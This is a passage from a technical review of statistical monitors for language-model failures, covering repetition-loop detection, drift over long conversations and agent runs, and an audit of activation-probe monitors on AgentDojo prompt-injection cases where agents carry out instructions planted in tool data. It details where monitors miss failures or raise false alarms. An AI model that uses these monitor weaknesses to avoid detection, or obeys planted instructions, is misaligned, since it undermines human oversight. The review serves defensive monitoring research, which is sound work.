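|---|---|---|---|---|
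| 1 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.145 | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.145 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.145 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

With an alarm threshold of 20, the floored version needs 23 loop tokens, however much healthy text came before. The raw product falls during healthy text and has to recover first, so after 500 healthy tokens that each score 0.23, it would need about 370 loop tokens.

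### What the floor costs

Suppose that at every token of a healthy response, the expected score given everything written so far is at most μ_0. Then no bet has a positive expected gain, and the raw product is an e-process. By Ville's inequality, it reaches 20 in at most 5% of healthy responses, however long they run.

The floored version has no such guarantee. If a fair bet multiplies the evidence by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the raw product starting from 1 still averages 1, but the floored version ends at 1.1 or 1, which averages 1.05. The floor cancels any part of a loss that would take the evidence below 1, and the resulting upward bias accumulates over a long response.

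*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves a weaker guarantee. It applies the floor just before each bet instead of just after, which leaves the alarms unchanged. It then shows that the statistic's expected value, whenever monitoring stops, is at most the expected number of tokens read by then. Any nonnegative statistic with this property is called an e-detector. If the alarm threshold is b, the average run length (ARL) is at least b, so a threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 healthy tokens before a false alarm.

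Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that the limit given earlier for CUSUM also applies to every e-detector: the chance of a false alarm within t tokens is at most t/b. An ARL guarantee alone is weaker. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm at the first token half the time, and at the seventh token otherwise, has an ARL of 4, but an e-detector with b = 4 can raise a false alarm at the first token at most a quarter of the time.

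For b = 20, the limit t/b reaches 100% after 20 tokens and is useless from then on. When responses vary in length, Ramdas's result lets the operator replace t with their average length. Keeping false alarms to 5% of healthy responses that average 1,000 tokens therefore requires a threshold of 20,000. In the example above, the detector would then need 74 loop tokens instead of 23.

Shin and colleagues describe another way to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new bet at every token, so the operator can choose initial stakes for these bets that add up to at most 1. But loops that begin later then take longer to detect. If the bet starting at token j has a stake of 1/(j(j + 1)), a loop that begins at token 10 triggers the alarm within 57 tokens, and one that begins at token 1,000 triggers it within 125.

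### Why log-probability misses a confident loop

A simpler monitor would track the log-probability of each token the model writes, compared with its expected value. It adds up

ln p(w_t) + H_t,

where p(w_t) is the probability the model gave to the chosen token and H_t is the entropy of its prediction. Entropy is the expected value of −ln p, so this increment averages zero whenever the model samples from its own distribution. That is true of sound reasoning and nonsense alike.

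Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. The entropy is 0.33, so the increment is +0.22 if the model picks the first token and −1.98 if it picks the second. The expected increment is zero. In a confident loop, the next token may have a probability of 99.9%. The increment is then almost always +0.007, so the sum barely changes.

Ettifouri and colleagues illustrated the problem with synthetic streams, 100 of each kind. The log-probability monitor raised alarms on 63% of healthy streams and only 42% of confident loops. The e-CUSUM detector caught every loop and raised no alarms on healthy streams, but the researchers built the streams to isolate this difference.

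A monitor can use uncertainty to detect loops by flagging unusually low entropy. Duan and colleagues found that entropy falls towards zero once a loop starts. However, confident, correct text also has low entropy, and the signal comes late. When De Negri and colleagues tested average entropy over a window of recent tokens, the median first alarm came roughly 500 to 960 tokens after the loop began, depending on the model.

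### Choosing the baseline

The e-CUSUM detector's performance on real text depended heavily on μ_0. Ettifouri and colleagues tested it on 100 school math problems from GSM8K, using 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They first set μ_0 to 0.15, but healthy responses averaged 0.23. With λ = 0.5, an average healthy token would multiply the evidence by 1.04, and at that rate the evidence would reach a threshold of 20 after 77 tokens. The detector raised alarms on 93% to 95% of all responses.

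The researchers then raised μ_0 to 0.41, the 90th percentile of scores on healthy text. On the 4-bit model, the detector caught 46% of failing responses, and 61% of its alarms were correct. On the 16-bit model, the figures were 56% and 57%. About 38% of all responses were failures, so flagged responses were more likely than average to fail. But the detector also flagged about 20% of healthy responses, four times the nominal 5%.

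As the previous calculation showed, a threshold of 20 guarantees nothing over responses of about 1,000 tokens. The condition on healthy scores probably also fails, because a derivation that reuses an equation can keep the repetition score high for many tokens in a row, even if only a tenth of all healthy tokens score above 0.41. Ettifouri and colleagues therefore treat the false-alarm rate as something to measure.

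These results also provide little evidence about detecting loops, because loops were rare. Only one of the 4-bit model's 100 responses contained a severe one. The model more often ran out of tokens before finishing, which happened in 49% of its wrong answers and 6% of its correct ones.

The full system also responded to alarms by deleting recent tokens and letting the model try again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on the 4-bit model and from 68% to 72% on the 16-bit one. Both gains could be due to chance, and the system used 28% more tokens.

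### Calibration by position in the text

A single baseline causes trouble if healthy scores change as a response gets longer. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) addressed this in a companion study, *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*. Their second detector scores windows of 64 tokens, with a new window every 32 tokens. It compares each window only with reference windows from about the same position in other responses:

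q = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (1 + number of reference scores).

If four of 99 reference windows score at least as high as the new one, q is 5/100, or 0.05. A small q means the score is unusual for that point in a response.

The betting factor is the average of γ · q^(γ−1) over γ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It is about 5.4 for q = 0.01, 2.0 for q = 0.05 and 0.56 for q = 0.5. If every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the factor averages 1, so the bet is fair. Using several values of γ avoids having to guess how extreme the scores will be in a loop.

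For the evidence to multiply correctly, each bet must be fair given the earlier windows. These bets aren't, because consecutive windows share half their tokens. A burst of repetition in the shared half can give both windows a q of 0.05. The detector then multiplies the evidence by about 3.9, even though the second q mostly reflects text that was already counted. Calibrating by position doesn't help, because it makes q accurate for a typical window at that position, not for a window that follows a suspicious one.

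False alarms on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, suggest how large the effect can be. The calibrated threshold was 11.43 on the log scale, which corresponds to evidence of about 92,000. Even a response at the 20,000-token limit contains only 624 windows, so if the bets had been fair, Ramdas's limit would have kept the chance of a false alarm below 0.7%. But 3 of 62 healthy responses (4.8%) triggered an alarm. Overlap alone may not explain this, since some healthy responses could also score high throughout.

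On MATH-500, the complete system raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.4% over 1,500 responses, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 2.8 points for the gain. Intervening at random points didn't help, although the random version intervened less often. In a smaller test, removing the floor left accuracy unchanged at 56.2% and reduced the number of responses with an alarm from 107 to 79.

On the harder Omni-MATH, accuracy went from 16.67% to 16.60%. Five out of six answers were wrong, but the monitor raised alarms on only 4.6% of responses, so it flagged at most about 6% of the wrong ones. Calibration may partly explain this. The researchers raised the threshold to 47.69, at which 14 of 299 calibration responses triggered an alarm. Because those 299 responses came from a set of just 300 problems, they probably included many wrong answers, and a threshold that rarely flags them will miss many failures.

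### Warning before the onset

Neither study by Ettifouri and colleagues marked where a failure began, so neither could measure detection delay. In November 2026, De Negri and colleagues introduced PREWARN, an evaluation method that treats early warning as a separate task from classifying a finished response or detecting a failure already under way. Only early warning, in which the monitor raises an alarm before the failure begins, leaves time to prevent it.

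The researchers used Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to sample ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 identified loops and their onsets, and human reviewers checked the test labels. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses would trigger any alarm. They then measured how long before or after the loop's onset the first alarm came.

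One of their monitors used only the length of the response and raised an alarm only at the 4,096-token limit. Every looping response reached that limit and almost no healthy one did, so this rule had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models. It never gave an early warning, because the loop had already used all the available tokens by the time the alarm was raised.

AUROC does not measure timing because it depends only on the highest score in each response. De Negri and colleagues showed this by altering the scores of three probes. When they shuffled the scores within each response, the first alarm came before the loop began in 95% to 96% of the looping responses that triggered an alarm. That share was 1% or 2% when they instead kept only the highest score in each response. The AUROC was identical in both cases.

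The main probes were linear classifiers trained to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. The standard version reads the model's own activations. An adapted version also trains small additions to the layers below the probe, which requires a second pass through those layers. The next table shows the percentage of looping responses that triggered an alarm for both versions and for the random monitor from the first section, which has the same 5% budget.

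| Model | First alarm before the onset, standard / adapted / random | Median first alarm, standard / adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 66% / 72% / 25% | 172 / 232 tokens before the onset |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% / 58% / 34% | 137 / 182 tokens before the onset |
| Mistral-7B | 26% / 39% / 17% | 108 / 44 tokens after the onset |

The random monitor does better in this table than it would in practice, because it raised an alarm on only about a third of looping responses. It gave early warning for 6% to 10% of all looping responses, compared with 66%, 59% and 26% for the standard probe. On Mistral, the probes caught about 99% of loops, but usually after they had started, so they are more useful there for detection than for warning.

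Adaptation more than doubled the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that the probe flagged, but it had much less effect on how often the first alarm came early. Once a response has triggered an alarm, further flags don't make that alarm earlier. Many of the added flags also came long before the onset. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a typical healthy response would have ended, so the probes may partly be responding to length.

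Early warning also depends on a fairly large false-alarm budget. With a 1% budget, the median first alarm came after the onset for every probe on every model. For the standard probe, the delay was 38 tokens on Apertus, 250 on Llama and about 300 on Mistral. The warnings also didn't always carry over to new kinds of prompts. On two sources excluded from training, the standard probe gave early warning for only 20% of Llama's loops and 12% of Mistral's, even at the thresholds set for a 5% budget.

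Duan and colleagues reported much longer warnings with a CUSUM on hidden states. According to De Negri and colleagues, it caught 64% to 76% of loops early, with lead times of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens, but had a false-positive rate of 24% to 34%. The lead times are not comparable because Duan and colleagues measured them back from the point where a rule detected repetition in the text, which comes later than the first token of the first cycle.

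### Requiring several flags in a row

Many monitors ignore isolated flags to avoid false alarms. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming safety classifier that raises an alarm only when two consecutive tokens are unsafe or controversial. De Negri and colleagues tested whether requiring longer runs of flags would improve early warning. They required 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flags and recalibrated the threshold each time to keep the same 5% budget. The results below use adapted probes that read the same layer as the standard ones.

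| Flags required in a row | Llama: tokens flagged in the last 256 before the onset | Llama: first alarm before the onset | Mistral: tokens flagged in the last 256 before the onset | Mistral: median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 66% | 15% | 76 tokens after the onset |
| 16 | 61% | 65% | 26% | 78 tokens after |
| 64 | 68% | 64% | 36% | 103 tokens after |

Requiring a longer run of flagged tokens filters out isolated flags on healthy responses, so the operator can lower the threshold and flag more tokens before the onset. The lower threshold starts runs sooner, but a run of 64 flags can't trigger an alarm until 63 tokens after it starts, and this delay cancels the gain. Comparing run lengths by the number of tokens flagged before the onset would make the longest look best, although its alarms come no earlier and sometimes later.

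The wait matters less for loops than for other failures, because a loop continues until the token budget runs out. The hallucinated passages in Itkin's data averaged about 11 tokens, so most would end before a monitor could collect even 16 flags in a row.

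## Long conversations and agent runs: when normal behaviour shifts

A model's output late in a long conversation differs from its output at the start even when nothing is wrong. The context has grown, the topic has changed, and an agent has tool results to work from. The formulas for CUSUM and likelihood-ratio tests nevertheless use one benign score distribution for the whole episode. Thresholds calibrated on complete benign episodes are safer because they allow for any drift that also occurs in the calibration episodes. But they have to be high enough for the part of the episode where benign scores are highest, and they fail if deployed episodes run longer or drift further than the calibration episodes.

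### How a slow drift triggers CUSUM

Let the average benign score in the toy stream rise by 0.001 per token, from 0 at the start to 1 after 1,000 tokens. Against noise with a standard deviation of 1, nobody would notice the change from one token to the next. The CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 adds s_t − 0.5 at each token, so its average increment at token t is

0.001t − 0.5.

The average increment is negative until token 500, and the resets keep the sum near zero. Over the next k tokens, the sum grows by an average of 0.0005k². It reaches the threshold of 11.5 after about 152 tokens, near token 650, though noise often triggers the alarm earlier. By token 1,000, the increments since token 500 add up to 125 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, so fewer than one benign episode in a million would avoid a false alarm.

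A higher threshold mostly delays the problem. Doubling it to 23 only moves the typical crossing to about token 715. Keeping false alarms at 1% would require a threshold above 175, but the weak 50-token passage adds only about 50 to the sum.

The same drift affects the highest-score rule much less, because the rule never adds up the small excesses. At a threshold of 4.26, its false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 14%. CUSUM combines weak evidence over time, which is normally a strength but makes it vulnerable to this drift.

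Length alone has a milder effect than drift, which changes the risk of a false alarm at each token. Without drift, a benign episode of 10,000 tokens gives CUSUM ten times as many chances to raise a false alarm as one of 1,000, so the false-alarm rate per episode at a threshold of 11.5 rises from about 0.16% to about 1.6%. Raising the threshold by ln(10), or about 2.3, cancels the increase.

Detectors of AI-written text show both effects. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), the detector Binoculars gave human text the same average score at every length. But a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts flagged 29.4% of ten-token ones, because averages over so few tokens are noisy. With a log-likelihood score, a threshold set on long texts was too strict on short ones and missed more machine-written text.

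### Thresholds for a horizon, a run length or all time

Moen, Nielsen and colleagues (August 2026), in *gridcp*, tested a detection threshold on streams longer than the length it was set for. Their software looks for a change in a stream's average by comparing the observations before and after each of a few possible onsets. They chose a threshold that 5% of simulated benign streams would cross within 100 observations, then ran the detector on 100,000 benign streams of 10,000 observations each.

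With a constant risk per observation, 5% over 100 observations would become 99.4% over 10,000. The simulated rate instead stayed close to 5%, because the detector becomes stricter as it runs. To raise an alarm at observation t, the squared test statistic must exceed

λ · (ln t + √(ln t)),

where the calibration sets λ. The expression in brackets is 6.8 at observation 100 and 12.2 at observation 10,000, so the requirement rises by about 80%. The result applies to length alone, since the simulated observations were independent and their average never changed. If the benign average drifted steadily, the evidence for a change would grow much faster than the logarithm of t, and the detector would raise an alarm.

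A threshold that grows this way can limit the chance of a false alarm at any time, however long the stream. Moen (2025), in *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection*, proves this for a threshold proportional to ln(t/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance. The delay is then of order

(σ²/φ²) · ln(τ/δ),

where φ is the size of the shift, σ measures the noise and τ is the onset. Later failures therefore take slightly longer to detect. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) compares this with controlling the average run length (ARL), where the delay grows with ln(γ) for an ARL of γ. The two approaches have similar delays if γ is about τ/δ, which for an onset at token 500 and a 1% limit is 50,000.

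The next table applies each kind of guarantee to the toy stream, using the simple bounds from earlier sections. For the all-time guarantee, it uses the shrinking stakes from the section on repetition loops.

| Guarantee | Evidence needed for an onset at token 500, in nats | Approximate delay | False alarms on benign episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARL of at least 1,000 | 6.9 | 14 tokens | up to about 63% within 1,000 tokens |
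| 1% over 1,000 tokens | 11.5 | 23 tokens | up to 1% within 1,000 tokens, more after that |
| 1% over a million tokens | 18.4 | 37 tokens | up to 1% within a million tokens |
| 1% for all time | 17.0 | 34 tokens | up to 1% at any length |

If the change begins at token 500, a monitor with an all-time guarantee detects it in fewer tokens than one with a million-token guarantee, because it uses more of its false-alarm budget early. If the change begins at token 100,000, the all-time monitor is the slower of the two and needs about 55 tokens. An operator who knows the maximum episode length will usually do best with a threshold set for that length.

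A short detection delay under an average run length (ARL) guarantee can be misleading. Moen and colleagues also compared two detectors on streams of 1,000 observations with a change halfway through. One had a 5% false-alarm rate over the full length and the other had an ARL of 1,000. The second detected the change faster, but about 63% of benign streams of that length would cross its threshold.

Rearranging short benign streams into long ones can miscalibrate a test. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, a November 2026 review, gives an example in which neighbouring observations were correlated. A test calibrated by shuffling individual observations raised false alarms on 48.8% of 1,000 benign sequences, instead of about 5%. Shuffling blocks of 20 reduced this to 4.5%, but the test then caught only 22% of real changes. Gridcp similarly joins random blocks of benign data.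 Both block methods preserve short-range correlation but mix early text with late text, which removes any drift over the course of an episode from the calibration data.

### Fixed and moving baselines

If benign scores drift in the same way in every episode, an operator can subtract the typical score at each position, as the section on the CRC monitor described. Drift that depends on the conversation is harder to remove. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 3 to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They replayed conversations in which a model made unusual claims about its own consciousness or about chakras. The probe then scored false answers as more factual than true ones on questions related to the conversation. Its scores on general science questions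 hardly changed.

The reversal happened even though the training data included prompts designed to make the probe robust to a simpler form of role play. It also happened when another model had written the conversation. The conversations were extreme role play, and the probe measured factuality instead of harm, so the result doesn't show how often a safety probe would fail in ordinary use. But subtracting an average for turn 10 can't correct a reversal that affects only one topic.

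A monitor can instead compare each score with recent scores from the same stream. In the drifting toy stream, the average of the previous 200 tokens lags by about 100 tokens, so it is only 0.1 below the current benign average. Subtracting this average from each score brings the average CUSUM increment to −0.4, and the false alarms largely disappear. The weak 50-token passage still raises the sum by about 24, compared with 25 in a stream without drift. But the subtraction would also hide a failure that raises scores as gradually as the benign drift does.

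Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found the same tradeoff in simulations of agents that exchange information and learn from one another. A monitor with a baseline fixed early in the run raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. A baseline that covered the latest 200 steps avoided most of them. But Helm and colleagues prove that once a lasting shift fills the whole window, the monitor is no more likely to raise an alarm than before the shift. A CUSUM with a moving baseline accumulates evidence of the shift only while the shift is entering the window. The researchers conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate every legitimate change and catch every gradual harmful one.

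Xie instead suggests suspending the old calibration after a detected change and rebuilding it for the new conditions. This suits a service that handles thousands of episodes. Within one conversation, the monitor would first need a stretch of output known to be benign, which may not exist.

### A decline that begins at the first turn

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, studied this situation in 100-turn dialogues. The user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and at every turn asked a question with one correct answer. A program computed the answers and controlled the difficulty of the questions. Şenol ran 30 dialogues with each of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The difficulty stayed the same in 12 of the 30 and changed at scheduled turns in the other 18.

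Each dialogue ran in two versions. In one, the model saw the full conversation, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it saw only the new message and a correct summary of the current state.

| Model | Accuracy with full history, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Accuracy with summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
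| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

The decline occurred even in dialogues whose questions stayed easy throughout, where accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary. These figures come from older models and don't describe current frontier systems. A newer model, Gemma 4 31B, was left out because even the hardest questions were too easy for it.

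Because of the decline, the monitors had no clean reference period. Şenol set thresholds so that at most 5% of the dialogues with constant difficulty would trigger an alarm, but with the full history, those dialogues were collapsing too. For most detectors that tracked accuracy, no threshold met the 5% limit. Detectors that tracked other signals caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

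Signals that don't require the correct answers were also uninformative. On GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20. Over the same period, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and a measure of logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model working from the wrong stock level can still reason coherently and give the same wrong answer every time.

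Şenol then tested the monitors on the version with summaries, where only the scheduled changes remained, taking the rules from GPT-4o-mini and applying them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. A CUSUM on average accuracy over the latest 20 turns caught 6 of 18 changing dialogues on Llama and 1 of 18 on Gemma. A simple threshold on coherence caught 11 on Llama and 16 on Gemma, but it also raised alarms on 6 and 3 of the 12 stationary dialogues, respectively. On Llama, the threshold barely distinguished the two kinds of dialogue, flagging 61% of changing ones and 50% of stationary ones.

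The monitor's design caused part of the failure. It needed a full 20-turn window and then skipped the first 20 window averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later removed this delay with a CUSUM that compared individual turns with a fixed baseline from turns 1 to 30. When it tracked accuracy, the CUSUM detected 13 of the 18 changing dialogues on GPT-4o-mini, 14 on Llama and 15 on Gemma. But its threshold didn't transfer reliably, and on Llama it also flagged 3 of the 12 stationary dialogues.

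A deployed monitor wouldn't have the correct answers needed to track accuracy. When it tracked coherence instead, the fixed-baseline CUSUM detected only 5, 5 and 8 of the 18 changing dialogues. On Llama and Gemma, its alarms usually came later than those based on accuracy. The fixed baseline also couldn't help with the full-history dialogues, because most of their decline happened within the first 30 turns.

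A single conversation also contains little evidence. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, its accuracy over 20 turns varies by about nine percentage points by chance. Şenol calculates that a single check with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 24 points. Dividing the 5% among 67 checks raises the drop needed for the same chance of detection to 38 points. The scheduled changes lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points.

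Averaging six dialogues at each turn lowers the 38 points to 15. An operator could use this average to see that a system is getting worse, but not which conversation has failed. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, since a monitor that raises no alarms in 12 stationary dialogues could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 22%.

### Measuring surprise against healthy agent runs

A monitor can allow for normal change by predicting it. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a small recurrent network on healthy agent runs to predict each step's measurements from those of earlier steps. If healthy agents usually search first and calculate later, the switch shouldn't cause a large prediction error.

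The monitor, described in August, has three channels: the text of each step, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and details of the action, such as the tool used and response time. For each channel, it measures the prediction error, standardises it against healthy runs to get a surprise score, subtracts a constant and feeds the result into a CUSUM. The alarm depends on the highest of the three sums. Averaging all the measurements would hide a failure that appears only in the uncertainty channel, which supplies 4 of the 43 measurements in the basic version. In Dubey's simulations, taking the maximum over channels contributed more than the choice of network. As in the CRC monitor, the threshold comes from the highest value reached in each healthy validation run.

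Dubey tested the monitor on real agent runs, inserting most of the failures deliberately so that their onsets were known.

| Failure | Share caught, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats the same actions | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors that lead to further errors | 17% to 100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% on four of five datasets |
| Malformed tool results | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0% to 20% |

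The monitor did best when a failure changed the agent's behaviour and lasted for several steps. It beat a detector without memory by 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the start of the failure, and by 40 points when at least nine did. It missed slow changes in the agent's goal because each step remained predictable from the one before, a weakness similar to that of a moving baseline.

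The false alarm rate often exceeded the usual 5% limit. In one set of runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures but flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. In another, where the agents sampled their output more randomly, it flagged 36% of healthy runs even after Dubey recalibrated it for that setting.

The definition of healthy behaviour was also specific to one model. A monitor calibrated on Qwen2.5-7B and applied to Llama 3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance, and flagged 75% of healthy runs, although the tasks and tools were the same. Recalibrating it on Llama runs raised its AUROC to 0.885. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures with a 5% false-alarm budget, about as many as random alarms would catch.

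Operators can catch some failures with a direct check, which needs no baseline. Dubey's simplest check recalculated the total in an agent's answer from the tool results the agent had received. It caught 60% of failures, compared with the monitor's 54% on the same runs, and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. Adding a second check, that the agent had made every required tool call, raised the share caught to 96%. Such checks work only when the operator can specify what a correct run must contain.

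### Learning the shift by betting

CUSUM and likelihood-ratio tests require at least a rough description of what a failure looks like. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns this while it runs. Before each new observation, the monitor selects a function f_t intended to take higher values after the change than before. It finds this function by estimating where the stream may have changed and training a classifier to separate the observations before that point from those after it.

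The monitor then applies f_t to the new observation X_t and subtracts the function's average over m calibration examples Z_1, ..., Z_m:

r_t = f_t(X_t) − (1/m) · Σ f_t(Z_i).

If the new observation is no different from the calibration examples, r_t should average about zero. The running evidence is

M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) · (1 + λ · r_t), starting from M_0 = 0,

where λ sets the size of the bet. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a betting factor in place of the likelihood ratio. For example, suppose the evidence is 3 and λ is 0.5. If the function gives the new observation 0.8 and averages 0.3 on the calibration examples, the evidence becomes 4 × 1.25 = 5.

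f_t can depend on past observations in any way, because the bet is decided by an observation the monitor hasn't yet seen. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. One version of the monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews. It soon settled on asking whether a review mentioned the ambiance, and was only slightly slower to detect the shift than a monitor that knew its true direction. The adaptive monitors also beat fixed ones on bird photographs and AI-drafted clinical notes.

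As with the e-detectors described earlier, an alarm threshold of b gives an ARL of at least b, but here the guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. In the experiments, 30 calibration examples were enough.

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the observations in the benign stream are all drawn independently from the same distribution. The monitor can't use the calibration examples to choose f_t, because it could then pick a function whose average on those examples happens to be unusually low.

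Separate reviews or clinical notes can plausibly meet these conditions, but consecutive turns of one conversation usually can't. The method learns what a shift looks like but keeps a fixed baseline for normal behaviour. If benign turns gradually become longer or more technical, they will differ from the calibration examples, and a flexible monitor will learn to bet on that difference. In a long conversation, a monitor that can find unexpected shifts could therefore raise false alarms about harmless drift sooner.

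## An audit of agent monitors on AgentDojo: what counts as one alarm

An agent may send dozens of requests to a language model in a single run, and the system around it may retry a task that goes wrong. If every alarm sends the task to a human reviewer, a false alarm anywhere in those runs costs one review. In 2026, Gao audited activation probes with this cost in mind, setting each false-alarm budget per task instead of per score. The audit covers four settings:

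| Setting | What the monitor predicts | One unit |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Whether a mistake could do serious harm | One input |
| Refusals | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse, before it answers | One request |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out a malicious instruction | One security case, attempted ten times |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | One task template, covering several runs |

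The high-stakes inputs come from McKenzie and colleagues. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment for agents that use tools such as email, calendars and bank accounts. Some of the data those tools return contain malicious instructions. Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and a program checks the simulated accounts afterwards to see whether the agent carried out that goal. The original version has 629 cases in four suites: office work, the messaging service Slack, travel and banking.

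Gao ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of 119 test cases. The monitor scored each attempt once, when the agent first called the model after receiving the malicious data. Of the 1,190 attempts, 602 reached that point, and these came from 82 cases. An attempt counted as bad if the agent then carried out the attacker's goal.

### The highest score per task

Gao calculates two numbers for each case:

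Z_safe = the highest score among its safe attempts,

Z_unsafe = the highest score among its unsafe attempts.

With an alarm threshold b, the false-alarm rate is the share of cases with at least one safe attempt that have Z_safe > b. The detection rate is the share of cases with at least one unsafe attempt that have Z_unsafe > b.

Suppose three safe attempts at a task score 0.30, 0.71 and 0.20, and an unsafe one scores 0.62. Then Z_safe is 0.71 and Z_unsafe is 0.62. At a threshold of 0.65, the case counts as both a false alarm and a miss. At 0.50, it counts as both a false alarm and a catch. In the test, 75 cases had a safe attempt, 38 had an unsafe one, and 31 of these had both.

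A more common evaluation would pool all the attempts and report the share of safe ones that the monitor flags, but that share doesn't show how many tasks have a false alarm. For example, with 100 benign tasks and ten attempts at each, a monitor might flag 50 of the 1,000 attempts. A reviewer would see anywhere from five tasks to 50, depending on how many of the flags fall on the same task. The rate per attempt is 5% in every case, and the AUROC over attempts could also be the same.

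Collecting more attempts would measure the 5% more precisely but would not distinguish the two situations. To tell them apart, the analyst has to know which attempts belong to the same task and count alarms by task. Repeating the same tasks also adds no independent units for calibration, because attempts at the same task share a prompt, tools and malicious data.

### A high AUROC and no detections

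Gao set the thresholds using 100 benign calibration cases, whose user tasks did not appear in the test. As in e-valuator, each threshold was one of the highest maximum scores among these cases, chosen to keep the true false-alarm rate within budget with 95% confidence. The main probe used the activations at the final token of the request, and a secondary probe used the average activations over the whole request. For comparison, a text monitor received the same conversation history and combined word statistics with forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

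| Monitor | False alarms at 5% budget, of 75 | Bad cases caught, of 38 | False alarms at 10% budget, of 75 | Bad cases caught, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2 | 2 | 15 | 22 |
| Final-token probe | 0 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| Text and final-token probe | 0 | 1 | 15 | 22 |
| Averaging probe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The averaging probe from the first section caught nothing at the 5% budget, even though its AUROC over individual attempts was 0.92. An artificial example shows how this can happen. Suppose every unsafe attempt scores above 92% of safe attempts but below the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92, but any threshold that catches an unsafe attempt also flags at least 8% of safe attempts. If the high-scoring safe attempts are spread independently over tasks with ten attempts each, about 57% of benign tasks contain at least one.

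In the real test, the threshold probably contributed to the averaging probe's zero detections. The probe raised no false alarms even at the 10% budget, so its threshold may have been higher than the test cases required. With only 38 bad cases, zero detections is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

The other monitors raised too many false alarms. Their thresholds were meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10%, but they raised false alarms on 14 or 15 of the 75 cases (18.7% to 20.0%). The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration maxima, so a new case from the same distribution would exceed it about 5% of the time, giving three or four false alarms in 75 cases. Gao calculates that, under that assumption, the final-token probe would have had a 0.17% chance of raising 14 or more. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the test cases evidently differed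 from the calibration cases.

At the 5% budget, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from the Slack suite, where its false-alarm rate was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall. An operator whose agents mainly handled Slack messages therefore could not rely on the overall rate. Every bad case that any monitor caught at this budget was also in the Slack suite.

### What ten attempts represent

The ten attempts represent a system that may retry a task, where an alarm on any attempt takes up a reviewer's time. They don't represent an agent that runs each task once. They also don't represent a monitor that stops the task at its first alarm, because stopping would prevent some of the later attempts. Gao labels all ten attempts before calculating the maxima.

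The choice affects the results considerably. When Gao kept only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 bad cases at the 5% budget and raised no false alarms on 34 benign ones. With all ten attempts, it caught 2 of 38 bad cases. One likely reason is that a threshold for the highest of ten safe scores has to be higher than a threshold for a single score.

When the analysis used only one of the ten attempts, the text monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on the attempt. At the 5% budget, six of the ten single-attempt analyses had too few benign calibration cases to set any threshold. None of these figures is a reliable estimate for an agent that makes one attempt.

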